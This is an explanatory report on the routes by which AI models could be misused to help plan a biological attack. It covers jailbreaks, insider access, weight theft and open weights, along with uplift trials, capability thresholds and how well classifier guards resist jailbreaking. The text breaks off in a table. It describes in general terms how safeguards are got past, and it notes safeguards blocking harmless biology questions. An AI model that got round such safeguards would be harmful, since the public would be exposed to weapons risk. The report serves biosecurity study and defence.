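# How AI models could be used without authorisation to help plan a biological attack: the routes and their relative likelihood

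## What are the routes, and who might use them?

General-purpose AI models, the programs behind familiar chatbots, can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, answering scientific questions or producing software. Their knowledge of biology is useful to medical researchers but could also help someone plan a biological attack. Developers forbid that use, so anyone who wants such help has to get it in spite of the rules. There are five main routes: tricking a public AI service, using access meant for someone else, abusing a position inside or close to the company, stealing the model, or downloading one that its developer has given away.

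The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several large developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025. They did so after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. These results do not prove that the models help, and experts still disagree about how much help they give. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged in its February 2026 risk report that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk of this kind was "very low but not negligible".

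### Where a model sits

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Training software sets these strengths automatically, adjusting them to reduce the model's errors over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting numbers are the model's *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

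Most people use AI models through a hosted service. The weights stay on servers in a data centre, which receive the user's request and send back only the answer. The servers may belong to the developer or to a cloud company; Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own platform. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, and anyone may download them.

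Some options fall between the two, including services that let customers adjust a model without receiving it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the public release of the weights as the important threshold. Before that release, a developer can update its filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or switch the system off, but afterwards it can do none of these things to the copies already in circulation.

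### Which safeguards travel with the copy

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and they act at different stages. When someone sends a dangerous question to a well-protected hosted service, the company may already have checked who holds the account. A *classifier guard*, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers, can block the question before the model answers. If the question gets through, the model may decline because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. If the model does answer, the classifier guard can still block the answer. Afterwards, monitoring may pick up a suspicious pattern, and the company can close the account or fix the weakness that the user found.

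Of the safeguards in that sequence, only the trained refusal is part of the model's weights. The rest depend on separate software and staff, so a copy of the weights file does not include them. Even on hosted services, the operator has to rebuild these protections wherever the model runs. Anthropic sends identical test requests to each cloud platform to check that they all block the same material.

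A model's training to refuse harmful requests is copied along with the model, but it doesn't give much protection alone. Further training can undo it, and Bengio and colleagues find this much easier with open weights than with a hosted model. They note that many users will lack both the skill and the motive to try, but a highly motivated one might. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it, a protection that holds up somewhat better when the model is copied.

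Publishing a model is also permanent. A website that distributes the model can take it down, which puts off casual users, but the copies on other people's machines remain. The developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

### The five routes

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Anthropic worries most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work across most questions in a field, because it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model's answers worse, would not be enough for a project of that length. The company admits that it is unsure of this and that brief exchanges might help more than it expects.

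*Trusted access* programmes give vetted users with a legitimate need, such as vaccine researchers, capabilities withheld from the public. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run them. Someone planning an attack could pass the vetting, or use the access of someone who passed it honestly.

An *insider* is an employee, contractor or outside tester whose work gives them privileged access. Some insiders use a *helpful-only model*, a version without trained refusals that companies keep for testing. For instance, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned such a model during Anthropic's evaluations. The category can extend far beyond a company's core staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that roughly 50,000 people had contractor access without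 classifier guards.

| Route | What the person must first obtain | Safeguards still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a public service | An account, and a jailbreak that keeps working | All the service's safeguards still run, though the jailbreak defeats some; the company can close the account and repair the flaw |
| Access meant for others | A vetted user's permissions | Usually trained refusals and monitoring; classifier guards may be off |
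| Insider access | A job, contract or testing role with privileges | Workplace controls such as vetting and logs; refusals and classifier guards may both be missing |
| Weight theft | A copy of the weights, and hardware to run it | Trained refusals only, which the holder can remove |
| Open-weight model | A free download, and hardware to run it | Trained refusals, which the holder can remove, and any filtering of the training data |

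An attacker might rely on somebody else to get unauthorised access to a model. Anthropic lists eight ways in which an attacker might get lasting help from its models, one of them redacted. The others include buying a jailbreak and using a stolen model that the thief has passed on. Even an attacker who could not break into a data centre might therefore get a stolen model from somebody who could. But involving another person adds ways for the plan to fail. Anthropic points out that the seller of a jailbreak would have to find buyers who would not report it, and that the buyer would run an extra risk of detection.

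The open-weight route differs from the other four because getting access breaks no rule. Licences vary, but they generally let anyone download the model and forbid only harmful use. The user needs no false identity, stolen password or accomplice, and no company monitors the conversation. The other routes should therefore be compared with this one. For example, jailbreaking a hosted model matters only to the extent that it gives better help than an open model.

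This difference is called *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what other models and sources already make possible. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds, an ability now limited to closed models may be downloadable fairly soon. The estimate is based on general benchmarks, so the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. *Distillation*, or training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities, can also narrow the gap without anyone copying the stronger model's weights.

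Judging each release by its marginal risk alone can be misleading. Every new model may look only slightly riskier than the last, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one.

### Who might try

Developers tend to be vague about whom they are guarding against. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies and found labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced", often without explanation. Four of the twelve described no particular actor for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes instead: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and premises, money, and time. This is useful because the attributes can vary separately. A small extremist cell, for example, may have knowledge and plenty of time but be short of money and equipment.

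**The lone individual.** Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, defines "lone wolves" as up to five people who act without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, with a budget of perhaps $10,000 to $1 million. Most such people would lack expertise, a proper laboratory and colleagues to catch their mistakes, but a few would have them. A possible example is Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher whom investigators suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001. Righetti concentrates on lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, are more cautious about how much AI would help. They expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and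 to remain limited by their laboratory skills.

**The organised group.** Chan and colleagues think a group is better placed to turn information into action because it can divide the work, pool skills and pay for premises. However, it typically lacks specialist experience, and more people must keep the secret. Some armed groups already use AI for other weapons. University of Cambridge research, reported by the Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used several commercial AI tools in combat operations and to design explosive devices.

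The standard historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, premises and scientifically trained members. It tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to make and release biological agents, but caused no confirmed deaths with them. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on three commuter rail lines in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

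Aum shows that a group can have both the wish to kill on a large scale and the money to pursue it, which is why biosecurity specialists still cite it. But its money and scientific staff were not enough for it to succeed with biological weapons. Later accounts mostly attribute this to gaps in practical skill, and whether a model could have filled those gaps is close to the centre of the dispute about AI and biological weapons.

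**A state programme** can draw on laboratories, trained staff, money and years of time. Righetti gives cost estimates of about $30 million for South Africa's past biological weapons programme, $80 million for Iraq's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state already has more of what it needs than the other actors do, so a model should help it proportionally less. But Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced facilities are available to use it.

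The actors who would gain most from a model are therefore often the least able to steal it. Google DeepMind says in its safety framework (in a passage reproduced by Zhang) that people with low to medium resources would probably get the most help with weapons of this kind, and that they are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. This reasoning is sound for an attacker working alone, but it is weaker if a capable thief publishes or sells the stolen model.

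### Comparing the routes

An easy route is not necessarily a dangerous one. A route's risk depends on how many people try it, how often they gain access, how much that access helps, and what they could have done otherwise. The usual starting point is a formula that appears in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), where risk equals the number of attacks attempted in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success would cause. To compare routes, it helps to split that up a little further:

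added risk = *N* × *A* × (*P*<sub>with</sub> − *P*<sub>otherwise</sub>) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of would-be attackers who try the route in a year and *A* is the share of them who gain access. *P*<sub>with</sub> is their chance of carrying out an attack with the model's help, *P*<sub>otherwise</sub> is their chance with the best available alternative, and *H* is the harm if they succeed.

If, to use invented numbers, 1,000 would-be attackers a year tried to jailbreak a service and one in a hundred succeeded, ten people would have the model's help. If all ten could have downloaded an equally useful open model, the jailbreaks would have added nothing to the risk. If the open model were much worse, the jailbreaks could add a good deal. For the same reason, blocking one route may achieve less than it seems to, because some of the people turned away will try another.

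Most experiments measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person does with a model than with the internet and other ordinary sources alone. The bracket in the formula differs because its alternative also includes other AI models.

An attacker has to get through every stage of the work, so the overall chance of success is the chances of success at each stage multiplied together. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives this as the reason why even very large help with the informational stages may not raise the overall chance by much while the physical stages stay hard. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person has a one in ten chance of getting the planning right and a one in a hundred chance of doing the physical work. The chance of managing both is one in a thousand. A model that raised the planning figure to five in ten would make success five times as likely, but the attempt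 would still fail 995 times in 1,000. How reassuring that is depends on how many people try and how much harm a single success could do.

The number of people who try is also the hardest to observe. Companies can pay testers to attack their safeguards and count the successes, but nobody has a count of would-be attackers. Righetti starts from the number of people with relevant training, about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology and 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He then estimates that fewer than one in a million of those able to make a virus would try in a given year. That figure is a judgement based on a handful of historical cases, which makes any comparison of the routes uncertain too.

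## How much would a model without safeguards help an attacker?

Each of the five routes ends with a person getting help that the developer meant to withhold. In the formula for added risk, the value of that help is the difference between *P*<sub>with</sub> and *P*<sub>otherwise</sub>, which multiplies every other term. A stolen model therefore adds little risk if the difference is close to zero, but if it is large, even a route that works once in several years deserves attention.

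The help an attacker gets also depends on the route. A jailbreak may yield only patchy answers, while some other routes can end with a model that has no working safeguards. Researchers therefore often test models with some or all safeguards switched off. This gives an upper limit on what a jailbreak could provide, but only a rough one, because a determined user might add tools or training that the testers did not try. Even a helpful-only model can underperform slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, notes that the version its testers used still occasionally refused biology tasks or did them badly.

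Researchers measure uplift with written tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials. Laboratory trials come closest to real work, but they are slow and expensive, so there are many test scores but very few laboratory results.

### Written tests

The *Virology Capabilities Test*, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a widely used test of the practical knowledge that working virologists rely on. It includes images as well as text. Candidates have to pick out every correct statement from a list, so guessing seldom works. Experts who could consult anything except AI models and colleagues averaged about 22%.

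In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to novices with and without AI models. The table compares their results with the scores of Claude models working alone, taken from the September system card and Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
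| Experts without AI | about 22% |
| Novices with 2025 models | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

During 2026, Anthropic changed how it ran the test, which moved some models' scores by three or four points. Small differences therefore mean little, but the trend is still clear. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the experts' average. Anthropic now reports the February figures only to track progress, since every model it listed had outscored the experts.

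The internet-only novices' 5.1% shows that access to the whole internet did not help them much. This is good evidence against the early sceptics' view that a chatbot could tell people only what a search engine already would. Jasper Götting of SecureBio makes the same point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), calling it "a pretty stark qualitative difference" to get the information already synthesised instead of hunting for the pieces.

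But a model that outscores virologists on written tests is not yet a substitute for one. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice would have to know what to ask and notice when the answer was wrong. Some automated tests may also be poor measures of practical ability. Anthropic plans to retire one of the tests it uses for known biological weapons because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work in reality.

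### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The trial used problems from eight benchmarks, all of which participants could do at a computer. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as philosophy and English, and alternated between working with and without AI models over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with AI access could switch between several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

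Novices' accuracy a little more than tripled with models, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large gain, but they were still wrong more than four times out of five. The headline result gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), not the accuracy itself.

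Expert scores were available for four of the benchmarks. The novices with models outscored the experts on three, and the experts scored higher on the fourth, 32.5% to 25.3%.

One of the eight benchmarks showed no benefit. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given everyone the key paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of a model's help to novices lies in finding and selecting material. But the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to answer.

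On most benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them. The novices often misjudged when to trust an answer, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. This suggests that uplift could grow as people get used to working with AI, even if the models stay the same.

The participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. Someone planning an attack would have no answer key, and so no way of telling which confident answers were wrong.

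Unlike the other trials described here, this one left the models' safeguards at least partly in place. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI access did not mention any trouble with the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct test would give, and it comes from exam-style questions rather than requests for a weapon.

### Drafting a plan

Anthropic tested this risk more directly by giving people two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

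The internet group scored 25% on average. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13 points), which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times the internet group's score. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, or 1.70 times. The ratio for the earlier Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53. All the participants' plans contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4.

The 63% score is a share of the available marks, not a probability of success. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because of a single error, since an attack has to get through every stage. The trial therefore gives good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but much weaker evidence that it brought anyone closer to a weapon. A better plan might still matter to someone who could find and fix the remaining mistakes.

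Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times would require its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. Opus 4 fell slightly short of that threshold, but 2.8 times the control score is 70%, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action".

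Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned Opus 4 themselves over three days. They judged that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but still made critical errors that would prevent many actors from succeeding.

Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It reserves the trial for models behind the frontier, where the result could show whether they need the stronger safeguards. Frontier models get those safeguards regardless of the result. This is a sensible choice, but it leaves outsiders without a comparable figure for the models they most want to know about. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

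### In the laboratory

A plan is only useful to someone who can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

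The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked independently on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before random assignment to groups, in how to use a chatbot. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were turned off. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

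Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, and the researchers had said in advance that their main measure of success would be completing all three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the trial found no significant uplift.

The trial could well have missed a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

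The rest of the data suggests a small benefit. The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in one core task, which 68.8% of the group with models completed, compared with 55.3% of the group without. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance in the full sample, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with models.

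Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest gain, though there may have been none, and an increase much above two and a half times looks unlikely for those people with those models. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result of the analysis they had planned. They also estimated that AI help made completing the whole core sequence about 1.3 times as likely, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to roughly 9%.

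The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find premises, buy equipment or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a committed person could take much longer. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

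Comparing the laboratory trial with the computer-based study, which used models of the same generation, suggests that a large part of the benefit disappears when people do the physical laboratory work. The two studies measured different things on different people, so subtracting one result from the other would not measure the loss. But the contrast fits what Hong and colleagues observed. Between the second week and the last, people with AI models came to think the models less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that they were missing out. Heavier users did no better than light ones in the task that had enough successes to analyse.

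### Is practical skill the real barrier?

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. Many biosecurity specialists think the lack of it is the main thing that keeps amateurs from making biological weapons. If they are right, a model that only produces text would not help an attacker with the hardest part of the work.

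Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, a US research organisation, argue that tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. They say people can put much more of this skill into words than specialists tend to assume, and that a model can explain whatever people can write down. Anthropic has made a similar but more cautious claim, that sufficiently advanced models may be a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge" and can help when a user gets stuck.

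People who take the opposite view can now point to the laboratory trial, in which almost all participants failed to complete the core sequence despite having models that did very well on written tests. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques are easier to learn by watching a demonstration than by reading.

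The trial partly supports both sides, though. Models seemed to help most with a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group completed it without a mentor or AI. Hong and colleagues accept that this challenges the usual assumption about tacit knowledge. If videos can teach such a skill, it may not be hard to acquire, even if it is hard to put into words.

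Some of the failures also came from gaps in ordinary factual knowledge rather than poor manual skill. In one of the tasks that few people finished, the models frequently got specific technical details wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Later models may make fewer of these errors, so part of the shortfall could disappear even if nobody's manual skill improves.

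Tacit knowledge still matters to some extent, because noticing a mistake is a skill that comes with experience. Anthropic saw the same problem when specialists tested Mythos 5.1 a year later. The model presented optimistic plans and readily corrected them when challenged, but users who did not know how to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward. A novice would therefore need a model that is right nearly all the time, even though an expert can work with one that is often wrong.

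The need for hands-on skill is a barrier only to people who lack it. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year. Very few would want to cause harm, but one who did would already have much of the hands-on knowledge and might be missing only one or two pieces from a neighbouring field. For this reason, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a single exchange with a model could sometimes provide substantial help. If so, the trials by Active Site and by Scale AI and SecureBio missed an important part of the danger because they tested only novices.

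They also tested only part of what an attack involves. Most evaluations measure how well a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen, according to Transformer. Götting told the outlet that the operational side is "a little less well understood". Models may be more useful on the operational side, which depends more on planning and less on technique. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong on high-level planning and logistics.

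Anthropic has not taken a side. In its February report, it cites the experts' disagreement over tacit knowledge as one reason it cannot translate good test results into an estimate of real danger. It is also unsure who the attackers would be and how skilled, and it has to use stand-in tasks because it cannot ask people to do the dangerous ones.

### What developers say about newer models

All these trials are out of date. They mostly used models released in the first half of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The results are best treated as a record of what mid-2025 models could do. Newer models' higher test scores make greater uplift likely, but nobody can tell from the scores how much greater.

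Developers have mostly responded by setting capability thresholds and acting cautiously when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI told reporters in June 2025 that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). The concern at that level is "novice uplift", or help that would let people with little scientific background do dangerous work. The news site TokenFeed has since reported that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, High for biological and chemical capability. If that is correct, the rating no longer applies only to a company's largest and slowest systems.

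Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

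In its August 2026 risk report (dated the 14th by The Next Web), Anthropic said it was now acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, according to the investment site Webull. The practical change was limited, because the company had protected its strongest models as a precaution since Opus 4. The statement is not a finding that the models have crossed the threshold, which the September system card still describes as difficult to establish with full confidence.

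A capability rating describes what the model could do, while Anthropic's risk rating also accounts for the model's safeguards. The company rated the remaining risk from known weapons as low but not negligible in August, up from very low in February. The capability rating is more useful for comparing routes, because someone who stole the weights would get the capability without most of the safeguards that keep the risk rating low.

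On new weapons, Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Its evidence came largely from specialists who worked with the model and then rated it from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insight that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0. No specialist gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model was still weak at producing new ideas, poor at strategic judgement, and prone to mistakes that take expertise to catch.

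Other results in the same document are less comforting. In an exercise on a defensive research problem, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using AI models. Two of the teams had expertise in the relevant field and three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without expertise beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is weak evidence, because there were only five teams and they solved a benign problem on paper. But it suggests that a good model can help a capable biologist make some progress in an unfamiliar speciality, a kind of help that the novice trials could not detect.

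MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for the September judgement, pointed out that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations run by people. Outsiders find these hard to repeat, and the chemists' ratings show how much the results can depend on who takes part. Mowshowitz objects to the threshold itself. Anthropic had reworded it to focus on whether a model can replace scarce experts, and he worries that this leaves out other ways a model could help with a new weapon. He is concerned about a model that speeds the work up tenfold, or that lets people do something they could not otherwise have done. He is not much troubled by a gain of 1.4 times, which he would expect from AI in almost any intellectual work.

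Anthropic's conduct suggests that it does not rely on its ratings alone. It blocked almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones, when it released Fable 5 to the public. It applied the same expanded restrictions to the public version of Mythos 5.1, even though it had concluded that the model did not reach the higher threshold.

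## How well do safeguards on public models resist jailbreaking?

The trials in which researchers switched the safeguards off give a rough idea of how much a jailbreak could help, but not of how often anyone could get that much help from a public service. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifier guards since May 2025. These findings are compatible because skilled testers can discover jailbreaks that an attacker could not simply look up.

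### What each layer adds

Trained refusals stop people who ask openly and give up when the model declines, but they are much less effective against anyone who persists. Anthropic notes that many effective universal jailbreaks for trained refusals are already public, and that they work on most current models that have no classifier guard.

A classifier guard is separate from the model, so a prompt that defeats the model's refusals does not automatically get past the guard. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a guard with two stages. A lightweight detector checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's answers. The system adds about 1% to the computation required and blocks far fewer harmless requests than the older design. The small overhead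 makes it easier to run the guard on every conversation. This matters because the guard can't protect conversations it doesn't cover, as The Next Web's account of Anthropic's unguarded contractor chats shows.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model running without the service's outer safeguards occasionally included potentially hazardous material in its answers. The best performers on SecureBio's refusal test use both layers of safeguards to decline more than 90% of high-risk questions.

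Account enforcement happens after someone has asked a question and perhaps received an answer. A ban cannot take back that answer, but it can interrupt a long project. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it used these cases to strengthen its safeguards. It had also planned to search stored conversations for signs of jailbreaks, but by February 2026 it had given this less priority because the results were seldom useful enough to act on. It did later list such monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks.

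A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to find weaknesses and report them privately. In Anthropic's programme, approved testers sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a monitored copy of a model. They try to get informative answers to eight biological questions that the guard should block. An average of more than 100 testers a month have taken part since May 2025. Broader jailbreaks earn more, and by February 2026 the maximum payment was $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

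The top payment was $26,000 when the programme's current form began, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic calculated that this was $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. For the same 50 hours, $45,000 is $900 an hour. That gives a hobbyist or security professional a good reason to report a jailbreak instead of publishing it. It would not tempt someone who wanted to use the jailbreak, so the programme depends on honest testers finding the same weakness first.

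Companies have also begun to automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says that the company used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to look for universal jailbreaks, equal to one chip running for about 80 years. When OpenAI learns of a jailbreak, it reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again.

Developers can quickly fix a weakness that resembles one they have seen before. In one experiment, Anthropic generated variations on jailbreaks that testers had reported and retrained the guard on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new guard took less than an hour and checking it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new guard also blocked more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

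Anthropic acknowledged in February that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately had taken longer than it had hoped, and that it was still working on the most recent one. It had warned from the start that a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix.

### Why the number of answers matters

Anthropic's case for its safeguards rests on its expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Only a universal jailbreak that largely preserves the quality of the model's answers could provide them. The company argues that such jailbreaks are hard to find, and it expects to notice and fix any that become public.

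OpenAI reasons similarly. It says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has placed barriers along the whole chain so that later ones stop anyone who gets past an earlier one.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would allow at most 9 to 18 days of access over a 90-day project, probably in unpredictable stretches. Up to February 2026, the record on public jailbreaks was better than forecast. Anthropic had also paid outside firms to look for jailbreaks on private forums and black markets. The firms found none, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or whether the firms had failed to get into the right forums and markets.

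In a public contest that Anthropic ran on an earlier safeguard, getting one answer was much easier than getting many. Testers had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguard on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours each on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. Nobody who already had seven answers got the eighth in under three hours of work.

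Unlike an attacker, these testers also had an automated grader that checked whether each answer was good enough. One question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Without a grader, a novice might accept a poor answer or throw away a good one. However, the result does not apply directly to the services people use today. Anthropic planned to use smaller classifiers with fewer false alarms in its products, and it warned that these might be easier to get past.

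### What if one session is enough?

If a single session could provide most of the help, several parts of Anthropic's argument would be weaker. A narrow jailbreak might be all that a person needed, so the many non-universal jailbreaks that have been found would start to matter. Fixing jailbreaks quickly would also help less, because a person who needed only one session could wait for a jailbreak that works one day in ten, while someone who needed regular help for three months would struggle with it. Account bans would usually come after the person had already received the help.

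The experiments on uplift give mixed evidence about this. In Anthropic's planning trial, two days with an unrestricted model were enough for people to write much better plans, but they would probably have needed more help to find and correct the critical failures that remained. In Active Site's laboratory trial, heavy users of AI did no better than light users. This hints that extra sessions may add little, but the evidence is thin because the researchers could check it in only one task.

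Anthropic's assumption is more convincing for novices than for trained scientists. A trained scientist might need only the single exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz worries about, and would be better able to check the answer.

Anthropic argues that even if its assumption is wrong, the safeguards would still reduce the risk, because the classifier guards are meant to block brief requests as well as long projects, and many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. But it is less confident in its protection in that case. In its 2025 report, Anthropic provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis and said that its own standard did not require strong assurance against them.

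The first half of that answer is sound, because a classifier guard can block a dangerous request whether it is the person's first or fiftieth. The evidence for the second half is weaker. In the contest, jailbroken answers contained about 70% as many of the expected details as answers from a helpful-only model, averaged over the eight questions. But testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, which may partly explain the missing detail. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model's.

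By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's testers are experts who set out to find strong attacks, so their jailbreaks may be better than most that Anthropic sees. Jailbreaks may therefore often reduce the quality of a model's answers, but developers cannot count on this against a skilled attacker.

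### How much effort experts need

The institute measures resistance by the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the researcher Xander Davies calls the measure rough, but it does allow comparisons. The table combines his figures with those in the institute's report and does not name the products.

| What the testers compared | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
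|---|---|---|
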